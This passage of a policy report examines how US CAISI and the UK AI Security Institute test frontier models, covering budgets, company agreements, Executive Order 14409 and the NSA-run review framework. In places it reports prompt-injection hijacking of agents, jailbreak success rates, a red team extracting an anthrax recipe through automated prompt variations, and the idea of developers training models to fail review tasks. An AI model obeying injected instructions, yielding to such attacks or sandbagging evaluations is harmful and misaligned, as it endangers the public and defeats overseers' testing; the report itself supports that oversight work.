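These benefits depend on officials reading the results and acting on them. Outsiders cannot tell whether they do, nor can they check the testing method. A low token limit or a faulty task can make a dangerous model look harmless, and independent researchers can catch such errors only if they can see how the testers worked. Companies choosing a model lose a comparison not written by the developer, and Congress has less evidence for deciding whether CAISI deserves $10 million or $100 million.

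The Kimi K3 report is a partial publication whose text omits separate scores for the American models. CAISI and the British institute found that K3 never achieved the most serious kind of software attack in 41 tasks, while the most capable American models did so in 20 on average. On the simulated network The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American group. These results show that China's best open model was behind, but they give almost no help to a bank deciding which American model to allow on its network.

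Developers' own safety documents have not filled the gap. Transformer notes that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and list none from CAISI. CAISI may have found some and reported them privately. American readers can partly rely on the British reports instead, but these reflect another government's priorities and do not show what US officials knew when they made a decision.

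As a compromise, CAISI could publish scores and methods after a delay and keep attack details secret. It published its summary on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 nine days after staff finished the assessment. The summary named the American models that GLM-5.2 matched and described its weak safeguards without explaining how to exploit them. The same format would work for an American model, although the developer might object to a bad score and, under a voluntary agreement, could decline the next test.

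### Reporting to the White House

White House involvement in running the centre apparently began in the spring. In Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a 12 October report by The Information, a senior Commerce official says Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage CAISI about six months earlier. That would be around April, the month Burns was removed. If the account is right, Cairncross was already helping to manage the centre when he and others told it to stop publishing.

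The administration was also planning to move three unnamed senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said that coordination problems with Commerce had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. Three people would be about a tenth of the staff of a 33-person centre, and a larger share of its experienced managers.

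The two former officials in the Associated Press account of 8 November described the new reporting arrangement as informal. According to NIST's careers page, last updated before either report, the centre reports directly to NIST's director. Under an informal arrangement, that could remain the official reporting line while someone else gives the centre its instructions. Congress would then find it harder to establish who had decided to withhold a finding.

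Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy group, wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do this work. Neither news report describes officials changing a result. But withholding a result is easier, and the June order shows that White House officials are willing to do it. Officials responsible for the administration's AI policy also have a reason to withhold test results that make it look careless.

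Others told the Associated Press that closer ties could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. The Fable 5 episode supports the point about prominence, since a CAISI official working for Kratsios might at least have been present when presidential advisers argued over the model. Kratsios has also told lawmakers that the centre would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. But the White House had already asked for $27 million in April, and Congress has yet to provide it.

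Influence gained this way also depends on who holds power in the White House. Susie Wiles, who coordinated AI policy across the agencies for much of 2026, has since left her post as chief of staff, and The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* describes the gap that staff changes left. In early October Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar. Clayton leads a task force that has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*), so the report should be due in about February 2027. If Clayton wants the intelligence agencies to lead on testing, CAISI's officials could gain little influence from their move.

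## US access to unreleased models: company agreements and Executive Order 14409

CAISI can test American models before release only because their developers have agreed. In June 2026 President Trump's Executive Order 14409 added a second route, also voluntary, through which a developer can offer a model to several agencies at once. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, makes the main decision on that route.

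### The company agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements, which the US institute announced on 29 August 2024. Under a memorandum of understanding with each company, the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. It would also research with the companies how to measure and reduce risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

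*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding, so either company could presumably have stopped sharing models without penalty. NIST did not disclose how many days before release the companies would share a model, which version they would supply, or whether testers would see anything beyond the model's answers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and left out some frontier companies.

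CAISI narrowed the second gap on 5 May 2026, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directions and the AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST did not name those partners, but they must include OpenAI and Anthropic, which brings the number of companies with announced agreements to five.

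The 2026 announcement is more specific about depth of access. According to NIST, developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. NIST does not mention access to weights, log-probabilities or written reasoning. Some companies may provide these, but the announcement establishes only black-box access.

The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities, and staff from other agencies can take part. Those agencies send feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security that CAISI convenes. For example, an Energy Department weapons expert could help judge a model's answers about nuclear material without transferring to CAISI.

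| Term | OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before and after release; no number of days given | Before and after release; no number of days given |
| Depth | Major new models; version not specified | Often a version with reduced or no safeguards |
| Confidentiality | No terms announced | Classified testing possible; no other terms announced |
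| Feedback | Suggested safety improvements, with the UK institute | Information-sharing to support voluntary improvements |
| Withdrawal | No terms announced; not legally binding | No terms announced |

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. That is about two a month if the count starts with the first agreements. A $10 million centre could staff only about 16 large cyber evaluations a year, so many of the 40 were probably smaller. CAISI has published only a few of them, so outsiders cannot tell how long a typical test lasted or whether a company ever changed a model because of one.

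### Models that need no agreement

CAISI needs no permission to test an open-weight model. It can download the weights, run them on its own or rented chips for as long as it likes, and study or retrain the model without the developer knowing. This white-box access is deeper than anything NIST has described for American closed models, but CAISI gets it only after the model is public, when nobody can recall the copies others have downloaded.

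The centre's first large study of this kind appeared on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and CAISI built others with universities and federal agencies. The widest gap in ability was in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

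In one set of security tests, AI agents encountered malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to obey those instructions than agents built on the American frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details inside the simulation. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

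Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the study as proof that "American AI dominates". In the study, an American model cost 35% less on average in 2025 than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, but by the following spring DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

V4 is the subject of the centre's most informative report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). CAISI ran the model on cloud servers and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's own published scores, to make sure that it had set the model up correctly. It then used nine benchmarks in five fields, two of them with questions that are not public. To combine the results, it adapted a method from school examinations that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together:

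probability of success = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the difficulty of the task, and σ is a function that turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI converted the estimates to a scale on which every 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times V4's.

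CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 matched models that were only two months old. V4 scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96% on a well-known public science test, but on PortBench, a private test of translating software between programming languages, they scored 44% and 78%. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it is unlikely to have picked tests to embarrass a Chinese company. However, it used small token budgets, so the absolute scores on long tasks are probably too low for both countries' models.

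| Model | Released | CAISI's timing | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | Published 12 December | 40% on the cyber benchmark Cybench, against 73.5% for GPT-5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Before May 2026 | Tested in April, published 1 May | About eight months behind |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | Finished 8 July | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | Published 23 July | 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2 |

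The gap looks smaller in hacking than in general ability. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's cyber skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. CAISI and UK AISI then reported that Kimi K3 completed the simulated network The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to attack the targets. The best American models had completed the network in six or seven of ten attempts, but their public versions have safeguards against such use.

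Testing Kimi K3 also showed how much easier it is to evaluate a model when its weights are available. The institutes published their results four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, so they had to test the model under the company's restrictive hosting arrangements.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* also measured political content. In Chinese, the model's answers matched about 26% of the Communist Party talking points CAISI checked for, compared with 7% in English, so testing only in English would have missed most of the matches.

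### What the executive order provides for

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to set up arrangements for unreleased models.

The agencies first had to develop a classified benchmarking process that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model has reached that score. Before deciding, the director consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and, where appropriate, other Defense Department officials.

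The benchmark measures only hacking, so the order's text would not cover a model that gave expert help with a biological weapon but was ordinary at cyber attacks. Its developer could still give the model to CAISI under one of the company agreements.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose "trusted partners" who will receive the model early. The partners are meant to use it to better secure critical infrastructure. A bank, for instance, could search its own software for flaws before criminals had access to the model.

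In the order, the 30 days come before the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners", which may be weeks before public release. News coverage often describes the 30 days as the period before public release. The order does not specify how long partners have access before the public does.

Section 3 also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that there is still "no opting-out" of NSA oversight, because the agency must build the benchmark whether or not companies take part. The NSA could run that benchmark on a released model, but the order gives it no right of access to an unreleased one. That would require a law such as the Gottheimer–Lawler bill.

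### Who does what

The order does not mention CAISI. When the lead agencies design the benchmark and the framework, they must consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, among other officials. The NSA director must consult certain officials about an individual model, but NIST is not among them. CAISI may well take part in practice, since it has more experience testing commercial models than most agencies, but the order does not guarantee it.

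| Office | Role under the order |
|---|---|
| NSA | Helps design the benchmark and framework; its director designates covered models |
| Treasury | Helps design both; leads a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds |
| CISA, in Homeland Security | Helps design both; advises on designations; helps civilian agencies and infrastructure operators obtain security tools |
| National Cyber Director and science adviser | Consulted on the design and on each designation |
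| NIST, which contains CAISI | Consulted on the design only |

CAISI's findings could still reach the NSA director through the National Cyber Director and the science adviser, who reportedly help manage the centre. However, this route depends on those two individuals, not on CAISI's position in the process.

This leaves CAISI covering a wider range of risks, while the NSA makes the formal decision on cyber risk. Commerce had made CAISI industry's main point of contact for testing, but the order created a separate route for models with the most dangerous cyber capabilities. A developer that uses both routes may have to supply the same model twice, unless the agencies agree to test it together.

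The order provided no new money, so agencies must pay for the work from existing appropriations, according to the Congressional Research Service. It also notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for its clearinghouse in fiscal 2027, and that it is unclear who has the resources to build the benchmark. The NSA is much larger than CAISI and can probably absorb the cost more easily.

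### The framework finalised in August

The White House finished the framework at the start of August and kept it private. An official told Axios that it "was complete by the deadline" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On 4 August, officials went through it with industry representatives in Washington. The Next Web reported that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not, so classification did not legally require the White House to withhold it. CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

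Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended the briefings. They told Axios that it defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". This wording may be broader than the order's, since a biological danger is also a risk to national security, but the agencies may apply it only to models that pass the cyber threshold.

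During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, record in detail who used it and limit its own employees' access. Officials from several offices would conduct the review, and they asked for versions as close to release as possible. Testing late versions makes sense for measurement, because scores can change a good deal between versions, as they did for Mythos Preview. But reviewers would also find any serious problem late, when the company has a launch date in mind.

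The limits on employees could be the most demanding part of the framework, because AI companies use their unreleased models for their own programming and research, and a month without a new model would slow that work. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) notes that many earlier proposals for governing AI ignored this internal use, and that an unreleased OpenAI model played a part in recent break-ins. If the rule has been reported accurately, the framework reduces a risk that a test before public release would miss.

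Open-weight models are outside the framework, which reportedly states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Smaller companies worry that customers will prefer closed models that the government appears to have approved. The exclusion also leaves out the Chinese models that most concern Washington, though their developers would be unlikely to give them to the NSA anyway. The government still depends on post-release tests, such as CAISI's, for those models.

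It is not certain which companies have joined. The AI Now Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia as participants. Nolan reported that the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the White House announced no agreements afterwards. No company is known to have promised to submit every qualifying model, which would be a stronger commitment than attending a briefing.

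After the testing framework, Trump published a separate document on 29 September, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The accord is voluntary and covers companies' internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Signing it does not show that a company has joined the testing framework. Microsoft, which the AI Now Institute lists as a participant in the framework, did not sign the accord.

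### What fits into 30 days

The timetable below is for a hypothetical American company that finishes a closed model with strong hacking skills, takes part in the framework and allows the full 30 days. It uses calendar days and starts when a nearly final version is ready. The 30-day limit covers days 8 to 37, and the lengths of the other steps are assumptions.

| Days | Step | Reason for the assumed length |
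|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | Agencies run the classified benchmark and the NSA director designates the model | CAISI and UK AISI published limited cyber tests of Kimi K3 in a week |
| 8–10 | Testers connect to the secured model and check that it works properly | CAISI made a similar check on DeepSeek V4 |
| 11–24 | Testers run cyber, biological and chemical evaluations side by side | Two weeks for repeated attempts and better elicitation |
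| 25–30 | Staff read transcripts, look for cheating and report to the company | Long runs produce long records |
| 31–34 | The company repairs a safeguard | Enough for a filter, probably not for retraining |
| 35–37 | Testers repeat the affected tests | Only the tasks that exposed the fault |
| 38–51 | Trusted partners look for flaws in their own systems and fix them | The order sets no length |
| 52 | Public release | |

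A month is long enough for a serious evaluation if the tests already exist. CAISI finished its 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2 within 22 days of the model's public release. Testers can run many attempts at once, so computing time is not the main problem.

Staff are harder to find. The large cyber evaluation costed earlier takes 150 person-days, so three of that size, for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, would take 450. Finishing them in 30 calendar days, or about 21 working days, would require 21 or 22 people full time. If half of CAISI's 30 to 45 staff run tests, 15 to 22 people are available. One model would occupy all of them, and a second company finishing a model in the same month would have to wait, accept a less thorough test or rely on other agencies' staff.

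Specialists could not build and check a new simulated network in that time, and nobody could recruit and train participants for a trial of how much the model helps people carry out a dangerous task. The company also could not retrain the model and submit the new version for a full second evaluation. If the first report arrives on day 30 and only retraining would fix the fault, the company must choose between delaying the launch and relying on filters.

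The limits on employee access could also hinder repairs to the model's safeguards, because engineers need to use the model to make them. The framework presumably allows exceptions for this, but the terms are not public.

The timetable also depends on what marks the end of the 30 days. If the framework counts them back from public release, as Axios describes, the company could launch on day 38. Trusted partners would then have to get access during the same 30 days as government testers or wait until the public release. "Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a company in a hurry could offer ten. UK AISI might have even less time, because the US has asked that American testing come first.

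### The NSA as both author and judge

The NSA helps to write the test, and its director decides who has passed the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that concentrating these two roles in one agency weakens the framework's credibility, because no independent party with the right expertise can validate the result or catch mistakes.

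Testing mistakes are likely enough to matter. A low token limit could leave a dangerous model unreviewed, and a flawed task could put a harmless one over the threshold and delay its developer by a month. In either case, the company would have trouble showing the test was wrong. Tech Policy Press argues that such "blackbox decisions" are hard to contest, and the order creates no right a company could enforce in court.

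The agency has another conflict of interest, which FAS does not raise. It gathers signals intelligence, so it has its own uses for a model that is good at breaking into computers. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. An agency that wants to use a model may not be the best judge of how soon others should have it. But few organisations know as much about how skilled attackers work, and a civilian body would have to rely on others for that knowledge.

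FAS proposes using federally funded research and development centres, which are non-profit bodies that do long-term technical work for the government, to assess the models. It suggests MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The Defense Department would choose qualified centres, and officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. The government already divides the work similarly for cloud computing, where outside assessors examine a service before an agency authorises it.

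These centres have secure buildings and technical staff. Their agreements with government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI companies for money and have no stake in whether a model counts as covered. They are therefore more independent of developers than the private auditors in the Anthropic draft bill, whom companies could pay. They are much less independent of the NSA, because all four already work under Defense Department contracts and an assessor may hesitate to tell its main customer that the customer's benchmark is faulty.

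FAS accepts that another assessor would add time and cost but considers the burden manageable. However, even three days spent handing over the model and explaining the tests would take up a tenth of a 30-day window. The agencies could avoid most of that delay by having a centre check the benchmark once, before any model arrives, and review a sample of decisions afterwards. This would catch a bad token limit or a broken task, but it would catch an error in a particular run too late to affect the release.

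The paper also recommends that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners. Early access to a powerful model has security and commercial value. Without published criteria, a hospital or software company that the government leaves out cannot tell whether it fell short of a standard or lacked contacts in Washington.

### How much secrecy the tests need

Keeping some details of the tests secret improves the measurement. If developers knew the exact tasks, those tasks could end up in training data and raise a model's score without making it better at hacking. A company that wanted to avoid a review could also train its model to fail the tasks. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 give this argument some support, since the model looked weaker on tests its developer had not chosen, including private ones. A published benchmark would also give foreign intelligence services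 a list of the attacks that American officials fear most.

But CAISI has described PortBench in general terms without releasing its questions, and it has published its token budgets and the formula behind its rankings. The NSA could do much the same for at least part of its process, which would let outside researchers find errors in the method without seeing the tasks. The argument for secrecy is weaker still for the rest of the framework, such as how long a review lasts or how the government protects a company's model, because knowing those rules does not help developers cheat on a test.

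Secrecy also creates problems for the companies. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model will reach the threshold, which makes it hard to plan a launch, and that foreign developers could face objections at home if they submitted models to an American intelligence agency. Companies that take part must also trust the government's security, since a collection of sensitive model details would itself attract attackers, according to the Congressional Research Service.

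The administration's case for speed is stronger. The agencies produced a framework in two months, whereas ordinary federal rule-making includes public notice and comment and can take years. Several generations of models would have appeared before a formal rule took effect. A private, voluntary arrangement is also easier to change when a test becomes too easy or a deadline proves unrealistic. However, publishing the framework would not remove that flexibility, because the White House could publish each new version.

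Nolan quotes three critics who hold quite different views but all want the rules made public. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours enforceable federal rules, wrote on X that a rulebook known only to technology companies "doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the process a "de facto licensing regime" and expects it to be more arbitrary than the Biden administration's approach. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to handle oversight, where people can see and question it.

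Thierer's description conflicts with the order's explicit ban on licensing, but the government's treatment of Anthropic makes the description harder to dismiss. Ten days after Trump signed the order, officials used export controls to force Fable 5 off the market. Worry about what might happen if it refuses now gives a company a reason to submit its next model, but the risk that a test result might become the reason for an export-control order discourages it from doing so. The published order contains no assurance on either point.

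## The UK AI Security Institute: large resources, no statutory power

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) receives about nine times as much money each year as Congress allowed CAISI for fiscal 2026, and Transformer puts its staff at more than three times CAISI's. But its legal position is no stronger than CAISI's. No Act of Parliament creates the institute or sets its duties, and it cannot make a company supply a model, answer a question or delay a release.

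### A team inside a ministry

UK AISI is part of a government department and has no legal identity of its own. Ministers can enlarge it, redirect it or close it without an act of Parliament.

This seems at odds with the Treasury's rule that significant policies need their own legislation if ministers intend them to last. The exception for small initiatives is capped at £2.75 million a year, and UK AISI's budget is 24 times that. The department presumably relies on an older law that already covers the spending, most likely the Science and Technology Act 1965, which lets ministers pay for scientific research. Such a power covers hiring people to test models, but it doesn't give them a right to access a company's unreleased products.

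It is not entirely clear which department is now responsible for the institute. UK AISI's website still placed it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology on 30 November 2026, but the AI minister's main speech of the autumn came from the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The Cabinet Office also announced a change in the institute's leadership in September. The government seems to have rearranged its science and business ministries, and responsibility for UK AISI may be moving with them.

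The institute's closeness to ministers gives it influence that a more independent body might lack. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), the institute's two directors wrote that AI companies' use of AI to build their next models had brought self-improvement without human involvement "a lot closer in recent months", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

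He also asked the institute to publish the letter that afternoon. In 2026, by contrast, White House officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews. The British institute has no more legal protection against such an instruction than CAISI has, so a prime minister could also ask it not to publish.

### The AI bill

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to regulate the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative plans, repeated the aim in vaguer terms that July. As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have introduced a bill to do this.

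*We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office's statement of 30 November on the government's AI plans, names one piece of legislation, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill sets security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. It would also cover data centres and managed IT providers, such as a hospital trust's IT supplier, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It would not require AI companies to submit models for testing.

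In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) said that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". He attends cabinet, so the promise carries some weight, but he did not specify a bill or date. Four days earlier, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) had described a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

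The November statement suggests the argument was still unsettled seven weeks later. The prime minister wants independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risks, and wants developers to report incidents quickly. He proposed both as principles for an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Meanwhile, he "asked" companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation.

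### Money

In June 2026, the AI Security Institute gave its funding as £66 million per financial year, with unspecified "long-term resourcing commitments". This figure is a planned budget. Units inside ministries do not normally publish their own audited accounts, so the institute's actual spending is included in its department's much larger totals.

The longer-term figures are harder to reconcile. In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues reported around £100 million for the period to 2030. In May 2026, the New York Times reported that the institute had £360 million in government funding, but did not say over how many years. At £66 million a year, £360 million would last about five and a half years. But the original £100 million plus four years at £66 million comes to £364 million, which suggests that the newspaper's figure covers the institute's whole life.

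The Prime Minister's Office mentions another £200 million from the 2025 spending review, in a sentence about AI testing and cyber defence. That review set day-to-day budgets for three years, and £200 million over three years is £66.7 million a year, which matches UK AISI's budget. The match may be a coincidence, but if the £200 million is UK AISI's funding, the present level is settled only until March 2029.

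The same statement says the latest Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It does not specify how much will go to each purpose. A tenth of the money would equal about nine months of UK AISI's current budget, but ministers could give the institute much less and still spend the money as described.

| Resource | Amount | Date and status |
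|---|---|---|
| Annual funding | £66 million | UK AISI's own figure, June 2026; planned |
| Total government backing | £360 million | The New York Times, May 2026; period not given |
| Research grants | More than £15 million | UK AISI, June 2026; period not given |
| National computing | Priority use of programmes worth over £1.5 billion | UK AISI, June 2026; shared with other users |
| Technical staff | More than 100 | UK AISI, November 2026 |
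| Top ordinary salary | £145,000 | The New York Times, May 2026 |
| New money for AI testing and cyber defence | £500 million | Announced by November 2026; UK AISI's share not given |

CAISI's $10 million appropriation is about one-ninth of the British institute's annual budget of £66 million, or $88 million at the rate the New York Times used to convert £360 million to about $480 million. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News put the share at about one-eighth, which would be right for the $11 million that some accounts give as CAISI's base. With the Technology Modernization Fund loan, CAISI had $15 million in fiscal 2026, about one-sixth of the British budget. The president's request of $27 million would raise that to nearly a third.

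UK AISI and CAISI differ less in staff than in money, which affects what each body can do. If 100 technical staff each earned £145,000, they would cost £18.9 million a year including the 30% for overheads assumed earlier, or 29% of UK AISI's budget. Another 100 policy, operations and strategy staff on the same terms would bring the share to 57%, though most of them surely earn less. In IFP's model of CAISI, by contrast, direct staff costs take 77% of the budget.

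Even under the higher-cost assumption, UK AISI would have about £28 million a year for computing, contractors and grants. A quarter of that would cover the model charges for about 21 of the billion-token evaluations costed earlier. CAISI could afford one if it had a $10 million budget. This difference helps explain why UK AISI can commission simulated networks and publish results at 50 million tokens per attempt, while CAISI's published study of DeepSeek V4 used small token budgets.

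### Computing

The £1.5 billion is the value of two national programmes, the AI Research Resource and a project to build a very large "exascale" supercomputer, not UK AISI's budget. Universities and other researchers also use these machines. UK AISI's jobs have priority, but they might use only a small part of the capacity.

Public supercomputers help with some of the institute's work much more than the rest. Developers run their closed models on their own chips, so a faster British machine does not speed up a test of an unreleased Anthropic model. The institute can use public machines to run open-weight models, retrain them to see whether a safeguard survives, and study how models work internally. UK AISI researches all the main safety questions, including how to keep control of a model that may be working against its operators, and academics with less computing power could not easily repeat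 some of this research.

### Staff, pay and turnover

UK AISI had just over 30 technical staff in May 2024, according to its list of past announcements. By November 2026 it put the number at over 100 and said it was still growing quickly. The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees of all kinds in May, which conflicts slightly with the institute's figure, though the newspaper may have meant technical staff only.

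The institute opened an office in San Francisco in 2024 to recruit there and work more closely with its American counterpart. Its pay ceiling is no higher than CAISI's, but it has hired people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British intelligence agencies. Many had turned down offers worth millions of dollars, and some described the job to The New York Times as a "tour of duty", which implies that they expect to leave.

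Avoiding conflicts of interest can cost recruits more than accepting a lower salary. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who helped found the institute and now chairs it, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 the newspaper expected it to be valued at $900 billion soon. Few specialists have that much to give up, but an engineer leaving a developer may face a smaller loss of the same kind.

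UK AISI's public pages give no turnover rate, but several of its leaders changed during 2026. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director in June. Henry de Zoete was director by late September and shared the title with Nate Burnikell by November. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung, until then chief technology officer, would also advise the government's AI Taskforce on security. Geoffrey Irving had left his post as chief scientist by October.

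The institute still has leaders after these changes, whereas CAISI's changes left it without one. Leung's new job may even strengthen the institute's connection to government. But the technical leaders of a body like this are hard to replace, because companies' willingness to share sensitive information depends partly on personal trust. Irving had also recruited researchers by explaining publicly why he had joined.

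### What the resources have produced

The institute had begun testing unreleased models by February 2024, within three months of the Bletchley summit. The numbers of models in its studies cannot simply be added up, because the studies overlap. But one paper, by McFadyen and colleagues, covered ten models that companies released within about a year, so the total since 2023 must be considerably higher.

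UK AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* on 18 December 2025, drawing on two years of evaluations. The institute can test models from several companies on the same tasks and see how fast the field is advancing. Anyone else would find it difficult to produce a series like this, because developers rarely give competitors their unreleased models and academic teams usually get access after release.

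In July 2026 the institute found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. When a closed model becomes good at breaking into networks, officials can use these comparisons to estimate how soon anyone will be able to download a model with similar ability. The estimate is rough because one strong open-weight release can suddenly shorten the gap.

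The institute also publishes tools that other governments and companies can use for free. It released its testing framework, Inspect, in April 2024 and dozens of ready-made evaluations that November. Because the code is open, outside researchers can check the software that runs a test for errors, even when the institute keeps the tasks private.

The institute also researches subjects other than hacking and weapons. Its large experiments on persuasion, published in *Science*, found that chatbots can shift people's political opinions. It has also worked on the problem of AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The institute's ample funding makes this range possible, but the range also stretches its staff, because one hundred people is a modest team for the whole research agenda, though a large one for cyber testing.

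### Testing Claude Mythos Preview

The institute's April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented recent test of a model that the public could not use. Anthropic had announced the model but withheld it from general release because it feared people would use it to find and exploit flaws in the world's networks. According to The New York Times, UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing.

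Anthropic decided which governments to admit, and it included Britain because it trusted the institute and wanted its opinion. Other countries' officials had to read the results. The New York Times reports that companies do not tell the institute's researchers how they train their leading models, while the institute describes its access as a "privileged" view of developers' approaches. Both may be accurate, since a company can explain its safety procedures without revealing its training data.

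The testers used the capture-the-flag tasks and simulated networks described earlier. The model solved 73% of the expert tasks and sometimes took over a whole network. The institute published its results six days after Anthropic's announcement. That is little time to run long attempts and read the transcripts, so the institute probably had access to the model beforehand.

It is harder to show that the test changed what Anthropic did, because the company had already decided to restrict the model when the results appeared. The institute may have influenced that decision privately, or may only have confirmed it. But the published findings were useful to others. Security experts cited them widely, and a bank that doubted Anthropic's alarming description of its own product could read an assessment by testers with no financial stake in it.

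Tests of safeguards have a more direct effect on developers. Xander Davies leads the institute's red team, which tries to break models' protections. In May 2026 a journalist watched four of its members try to obtain instructions for making weaponized anthrax. The model refused at first. The team then used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated variations, and the model eventually produced a list of equipment and a recipe. The team had also recently spent about six hours getting OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking advice.

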